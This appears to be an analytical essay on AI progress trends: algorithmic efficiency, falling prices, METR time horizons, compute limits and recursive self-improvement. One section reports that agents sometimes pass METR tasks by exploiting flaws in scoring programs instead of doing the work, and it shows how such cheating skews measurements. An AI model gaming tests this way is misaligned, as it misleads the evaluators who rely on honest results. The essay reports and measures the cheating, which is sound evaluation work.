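352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Better algorithms have added about 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two factors account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The 3.7× factor comes from a 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, a mistake that wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

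If the benefit of an invention grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers whose training budgets grow 4.1× a year. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. The 63% is consistent with an advantage over the LSTM that grows roughly as the cube root of compute, since the cube root of 4.1 is 1.6.

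So the gain from better algorithms (A in the formula E = C · A) may depend on the amount of training compute (C). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if automated researchers suddenly found much better algorithms, most of the benefit would come only once more chips were available.

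This result is uncertain, partly because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 2023 budgets. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a lot, although the two large changes still explain most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25% bigger or smaller. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also reported negligible changes in slope among published models. But newer models tend to be larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate, so that finding isn't strong evidence against the experiments.

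Dependence on scale also can't explain all recent progress. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities improved over a year in which training compute barely grew, and better data seems a more likely cause. The experiments only cover innovations up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models.

### What falling prices show

Model prices are public, so they are a useful check when training compute is secret. If better algorithms make a given capability cheaper to produce, its price should fall.

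Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year from April 2023 to March 2025, depending on the benchmark and the level. But a newer model may use many more tokens to produce an answer, so the price of an answer may fall more slowly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Measured this way, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

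They then tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep profit margins low. After dividing the fall in prices by the fall in hardware costs, they estimated that algorithms contributed about 3× a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

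That is close to the 2024 estimate for training. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both with a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and remarks that the three agree closely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats the match between the training and inference rates as a sign that they are right.

The two rates measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A developer can get the same performance from a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, by using more compute in training, either to train the small model for longer or to train a large model to teach it. The usual rule of thumb is that making inference ten times cheaper takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Some of the fall in prices may therefore come from bigger training budgets instead of better methods.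 Prices also reflect profits, discounts and attempts to win market share. The best available performance is also getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year.

A broader price index shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares 21,024 list prices with the capabilities of the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

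Zhu's index covers the whole market, while most of the earlier studies followed the cheapest model that passed a threshold. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the cheapest capable models in Zhu's own data became only 37% to 57% cheaper a year, depending on the threshold. The later period and the choice of thresholds probably matter too.

Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI was becoming 13× cheaper each year, an estimate that accounts for the number of tokens a task takes. The two findings don't really conflict, because Zhu's series for tasks includes only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's trend, and Zhu says the series can't test Epoch's figure.

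### Steady progress or a few jumps?

Zhu's price index fell in steps. Half of its total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. Companies release models only every few months, so prices would move in steps even if researchers improved their methods a little every day.

The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers are better evidence, because they trace most of a decade's measured progress to two changes. Reasoning models may be a third such change, worth about another tenfold gain. But a single large change can look like steady progress on a chart. If an invention's advantage grows with compute and compute grows exponentially, the measured gain follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years. Hundreds of small improvements could produce the same line.

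Better statistics are unlikely to settle the matter with the data now available. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in capability scores. On simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Estimating the quality of algorithms is even harder because it also requires knowing each model's training compute, which developers have mostly stopped publishing.

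The data support rapid progress on average. Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020 that a rate of 2× every five years would clearly show that algorithmic progress had slowed, and every central estimate for language models is much faster than that. But the data don't show that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of compute. If much of the gain comes from a few inventions that help more as training runs grow, then growth of 15× or 50× a year in effective compute isn't the product of two independent trends, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

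## Are AI capabilities themselves growing exponentially?

The length of software tasks that frontier models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and by 2026 it was doubling about every four months. This is the best evidence that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, but it comes from tasks that software can check automatically. On real research work inside AI companies, models succeed only at much shorter tasks, and the growth is harder to measure.

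The measure behind this result is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, the non-profit that also investigated Anthropic's acceleration, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wanted something easier to interpret than a benchmark score, since people can't tell from a score of 70% on a programming test how much work a model can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

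METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

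Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, but repairing a complex system might count as one long task if each fix reveals a new fault.

METR then chooses a harness for the model and runs the agent six times on each task. After checking the runs for cheating, it fits a curve to the results:

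P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and H and β are determined by the fit. Plotted against the logarithm of t, P follows a logistic curve, an S shape that falls from 1 to 0, and a larger β makes the fall steeper. P is one half when t equals H, so H is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose Heron has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. The curve predicts that it will complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The predicted success rate reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person less than five minutes.

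Heron's eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so Heron may work for much less than eight hours. Its chance of success also varies between eight-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

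### From four minutes to a working week

The table combines figures from several METR releases. The four oldest come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
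|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | Before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |
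| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | After, with new tasks |

The correction concerned regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR had applied it wrongly, and fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

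Changing the task set can affect a model's measured time horizon more than that. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the expanded set.

METR and the researchers who use its data have also published several doubling times:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Before or after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | Before |
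| Since 2019, expanded tasks for newer models | 196 days | Before |
| Since 2023, expanded tasks | 131 days | Before |
| Since 2024, expanded tasks | 89 days | Before |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months, or 110 days | After |

The commonly quoted figure of four months applies to the later part of this series. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes it to the original chart, but Kwa and colleagues reported about seven months, with a possible acceleration since 2024.

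The correction doesn't change these rates much. Lowering the last value in a series by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. A series that doubles every 89 days doubles just over eight times in two years, so the correction would lengthen its doubling time to about 93 days.

The choice between the rates matters far more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon one year later would be:

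12 × 2^(365/207) ≈ 41 hours

12 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 83 hours

12 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 206 hours

In 40-hour weeks, that is one, two or five weeks of work. All three projections use the same starting point and the same assumption of exponential growth.

GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, provides a rough check on the three rates. They would have predicted 24, 36 and 62 hours, and "about a working week" is closest to the 36 hours predicted by the 131-day trend. This is only one model, though, and METR had changed its tasks in between.

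### Where to start the line

A fit that begins in 2019 averages slower early growth with faster recent growth, so a fit that begins later will show a faster rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

The trend from the later start has predicted better so far. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months (METR, 2026). At 207 days per doubling, they would have grown only 2.5-fold. But a short window contains few models, so a single release can shift its slope, as with training compute.

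The uncertainty ranges on such projections can be misleadingly narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends trends from 2019 and 2023 and calculates its ranges by resampling the models 10,000 times. The ranges therefore reflect how much the result depends on which models are in the sample, but not on METR's choice of tasks.

A falling doubling time raises the possibility of hyperbolic growth. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted best. It rejected an S-shaped curve because there was no sign of a slowdown. Most of the acceleration came after that test, so the test can't settle whether growth is now hyperbolic. The November doubling time of 110 days is some evidence against hyperbolic growth, which would have made it shorter than the 89 days METR had found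 in January.

### Why Epoch's index rises in a straight line

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like Ho and colleagues' work on algorithmic progress, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two.

This index is growing linearly. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, at 167, an increase of about 16 points a year. Epoch's fitted trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

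This doesn't contradict METR, because the index behaves like a logarithm. METR's curve can be rewritten so that the chance of success depends on:

β(ln H − ln t)

Here ln H corresponds to the model's ability and ln t to the task's difficulty. If the ability in this formula rises by the same amount each year, H grows by the same factor each year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) likewise treats METR's method as a form of item-response theory, the statistical approach examiners use to compare people who have taken different tests.

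In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that about five points on Epoch's index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. If the index rises 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 to 3.2 times a year, or once every 114 to 130 days. So a straight line on Epoch's index and a four-month doubling time on METR's chart could describe the same progress.

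Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither of them can show the true shape of AI progress, because nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. On an interval scale, each step is the same increase in the quantity measured, as each degree Celsius is for temperature. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but a ten-point gain could be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a huge one in another.

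Lewis is right about capability in general. But an hour of human work, unlike an index point, has a meaning outside the test, so it makes sense to ask whether the hours are growing exponentially. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate through both ranges, progress measured by difficulty would be speeding up.

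Progress looks different again on a third scale, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to compare models. The figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a large one by GPT-6.2. The time horizon grew about a hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but perplexity covers only pre-training, so it misses reasoning and the other gains from post-training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the sudden improvement is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

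The straight line on the capabilities index may be bending upward. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, so the average rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was only about 10 points a year. Anthropic's internal index suggests a sharper acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range for that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

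That estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% faster than Epoch's trend for the whole frontier, so the case for a recent doubling in speed depends mostly on one company's unpublished data.

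### Benchmarks with a ceiling

Scores on individual benchmarks often rise far more suddenly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43 between those dates. Epoch then declared the benchmark saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

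A score with a ceiling of 100% will usually follow an S shape however ability grows, because models first fail nearly every problem and later solve nearly every one. The S is steeper when the problems are closer in difficulty. If one benchmark's problems are four times as spread out in difficulty as another's, the same steady progress takes four times as long to raise the score from 5% to 95%. A jump like the one on FrontierMath might therefore mean that progress was fast, or that the problems were similar in difficulty, so models became able to solve them at about the same time.

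The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments by acting in them. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this result used a specialised harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, so the growth curve would look very different depending on which harness was used.

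Saturated benchmarks show that models can now solve problems they recently couldn't. But a benchmark doesn't measure how much harder the problems could have been for a model that scores 99%, or how close a model that scores 0% was to solving any.

### The 50% bar, missing long tasks and cheating

Many people wouldn't hand over a task to a system that fails half the time. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tests among them could change the result.

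METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard should shorten the horizon without changing how fast it grows. The formula implies equal growth rates if β stays constant, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a different curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. The choice of curve changes the length of task an agent can complete very reliably, but if the curve's shape stays fixed, the doubling time is again the same at every success rate.

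A shortage of long tasks is harder to get around. Of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR (2026) described the set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had already suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

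METR responded by adding much longer tasks, and the trend continued at about 3.6 months per doubling, which suggests that the earlier growth wasn't just a product of the old task set. But the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". For example, it is expensive to time a person on a week-long task even once.

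An agent can sometimes cheat by passing a test without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR has to judge how to score these runs. It looks for them with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, METR didn't consider its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust because they depended so much on how it counted cheating.

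An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Heron attempts 40 tasks that each take a person 16 hours and passes 20, six of them by cheating. With β at 1, its horizon is 16 hours if the cheats count as successes, 8.6 hours if they count as failures, and 11.2 hours if those six runs are left out.

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, so the choice between them moves Heron by just under one doubling, or about four months on the current trend. That hardly affects a trend over several years, but it would matter more over a single year, especially if newer models cheat more often than older ones.

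### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They have complete instructions and a clear test for success, and the people METR times are new to them, like freelancers on their first day. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR was cautious from the beginning, reporting in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly simple remote office work. People nevertheless shared the chart as a sign that AI would soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

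METR's November update included some tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where software can't check the answers.

METR has also found exponential trends in several fields besides programming, but the time horizons differ greatly from field to field. A model that can do a week's work in one profession may therefore not be able to do so in another.

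Naam's criticism concerns AI research itself. Using the companies' internal figures, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths predicted from Epoch's index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

Part of this gap arises because a task's length depends on whose time is measured. Someone who knows a project well can finish a task up to ten times faster than one of METR's newcomers, so the same task has a shorter length inside the company. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap unexplained.

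If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag test results by about five doublings, or 20 months at the current rate. Naam accepts that exponential growth could quickly overcome a fixed gap, but he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based projections.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

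Both accounts can be right. A rough calculation is to fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

| | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, as agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed. The 80% horizon, the length of task they could do reliably, hardly grew. This means β in the formula fell, so METR's argument that both horizons should double together doesn't hold here.

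This calculation is fragile because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. The result matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted the success rates first. The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems.

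OpenAI also warns, according to iXBT.com, that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If the staff moved on to harder tasks, the success rates understate the models' progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like the work OpenAI's researchers do.

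## How long can the growth continue?

The compute behind frontier AI can probably keep growing at close to its present rate through 2027. Growth will probably slow from about 2028, because by then the leading developers will have used up the easiest ways to grow faster than the chip industry. How much that would slow progress in capabilities depends on how much compute AI research needs and how much of the research AI systems can take over.

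Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. At that pace, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of several limits would allow.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
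| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays on current hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns from batches of text one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the network. Larger batches speed up training only up to a point, so even a developer with unlimited chips couldn't fit an arbitrarily large run into nine months.

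Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of 2030, and that power would probably run short first, followed by chips. The forecast has held up so far. If compute had grown 4× a year from the study's reference model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest runs would have reached about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026, which is the low end of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. From Astra's estimated range, compute would have to grow 3.2× to 3.6× a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

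### Electricity and local opposition

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. That is more than all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, could draw in 2024.

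Epoch expected about 30 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity to be available for AI in 2030. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. That is a thin margin over 6 gigawatts, and it depends on utilities and local governments letting the companies build.

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

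Most of that capacity will never be built. Developers often apply for more sites than they will use, and the chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would not come to Texas. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September the grid operator, ERCOT, conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in the top tier of its queue and excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study. Even the top tier has more than twice the capacity that Epoch expected all US AI data centres to have in 2030, so a lack of willing builders isn't limiting growth.

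In September, Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits, and the state began issuing those again on 16 November. Some reports that month said that Texas had lifted its freeze, but as of 28 November, National Law Review found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium.

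The pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an estimate that Texas has about a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030. That share puts a rough upper limit on the pause's effect. If US capacity was about to grow 2.5× in a year, and Texas lost all of its quarter of that year's additions with nothing moving elsewhere, US capacity would still grow about 2.1×.

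Voters in nine states added further limits on 3 November. Sources disagree about how many measures there were:

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) | 41 measures, 40 of them decided in favour of limits |
| Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* | 45 measures, some still uncounted |
| FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) | 44 restrictive measures approved |
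| Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026* | At least 50 in all of 2026; 46 of the 47 decided favoured limits |

The last count covers the whole year, which explains part of the difference. The others can't all be based on the same definition of a data-centre measure, since 44 approvals don't fit into a total of 41. But they all show that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

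Many of the measures cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That can power fewer than 15,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each, which rules out even the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Other measures last only 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

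These rules are local, though, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect developers to move to other states. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a figure from The Economist that local opposition had cancelled about $85 billion of US projects over three years. That is about a ninth of what the largest data-centre operators were expected to invest in 2026 alone. Opposition will matter more if whole states follow Texas, because developers would have fewer places to go.

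### Chips, memory and training data

A nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 21 million H100-equivalents at Heron's useful speed. That is slightly more than the five main chip companies had sold in total by the end of 2025.

Chip production could slow a lot and still supply enough chips for the run. If yearly sales grew only 1.5× instead of the current 2.5×, the companies would have sold about 185 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would need 11% of them. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one developer could gather 10% to 40% of the supply. The tightest parts of the supply chain at the time were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch expected manufacturers' planned expansions to relieve both.

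Frontier developers' computing power can't keep growing faster than the world's total for much longer. OpenAI's grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held a quarter of the world's compute in 2025 and kept growing 4× a year while the total grew 2.6×, they would hold all of it in a little over three years. Their growth will have to slow before then, because Google, Meta and the Chinese companies won't give up their chips.

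Running models for users, known as inference, also takes up hardware that could be used for training. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A year or so earlier, AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. If inference went from a third of all compute to two thirds over three years, the compute left for training and experiments would grow only 2× a year while the total grew 2.5×.

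Training data is a looser limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch thought images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. Its estimate of how much compute this data could support is uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training data together, so compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, which magnifies a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens.

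Reinforcement learning has since changed what developers need, because a model can also train on its own attempts at tasks that software can check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats better filtering of web text as a one-time gain but suggests that AI could help build new reinforcement-learning tasks. So developers may run short of data first for work that software can't check, which is also where models are weakest now.

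### Money

If investment by the 14 largest data-centre operators kept growing 1.67× a year, it would rise from nearly $750 billion in 2026 to $5.8 trillion in 2030, equal to nearly a fifth of today's US economy. Investment growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

A single system would be easier to pay for. In April 2025, Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power and would cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Several companies already invest close to that much in a year.

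The developers' revenue has grown about 3× a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. If investors lost confidence and spending on chips stopped growing, new computing power would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which is 1.49× a year. Investment is the limit that could cut growth most suddenly, because investors can change their minds in a week, while power stations take years to build.

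Epoch AI's 2024 study set aside investment decisions and did not include opposition to data centres among the limits on growth it examined. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch report, still forecasts exponential growth to 2030, but lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons it might not continue. Events in 2026 support giving these factors more weight.

### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

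Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the link between compute and METR's time horizon. In simplified notation, it has two equations:

g_H = γ (g_C + g_A)

g_A = r · g_X

Each g is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. H is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and X is the compute used for experiments. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, g, the equations combine into:

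g_H = γ (1 + r) g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew about 2.2× a year instead of 5×, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight months.

The result depends on the second equation. The paper uses an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's r, which implies that algorithmic progress contributes almost half of the growth. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate regardless of how much compute researchers had, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter instead of a half.

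Nobody has measured how far researchers can substitute thought for experiments. Experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that they matter a great deal, although a company with plenty of chips would run many experiments even if it could manage with fewer. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the substitution from changes in wages and compute prices, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, the loss from halving compute growth fell only from 50% to about 45%.

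Their test of the first equation was also limited. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, flattening slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, larger models gain less from each doubling of compute, and a slowdown would cause longer delays.

OpenAI's spending projections show its compute growth slowing from about 2028. Based on these projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% success, they forecast a delay of seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

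The forecast left out acceleration from AI doing AI research. It also assumed that horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates, which was reasonable for data from 2019 to 2025. Horizon growth has since sped up, but growth in known training compute has not sped up to match, so the old ratio between the two no longer holds. Reasoning models, better data or help from AI could each have changed it.

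### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research by AI could make up for slower compute growth if the feedback is strong enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors work out how strong that is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The condition is:

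(return to research) × (research gain from capabilities) × (capability gain from algorithms) > 1

Each term measures how strongly one link in the loop responds to the link before it. If the product of the terms is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and progress slows unless something else grows. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it is faster than exponential.

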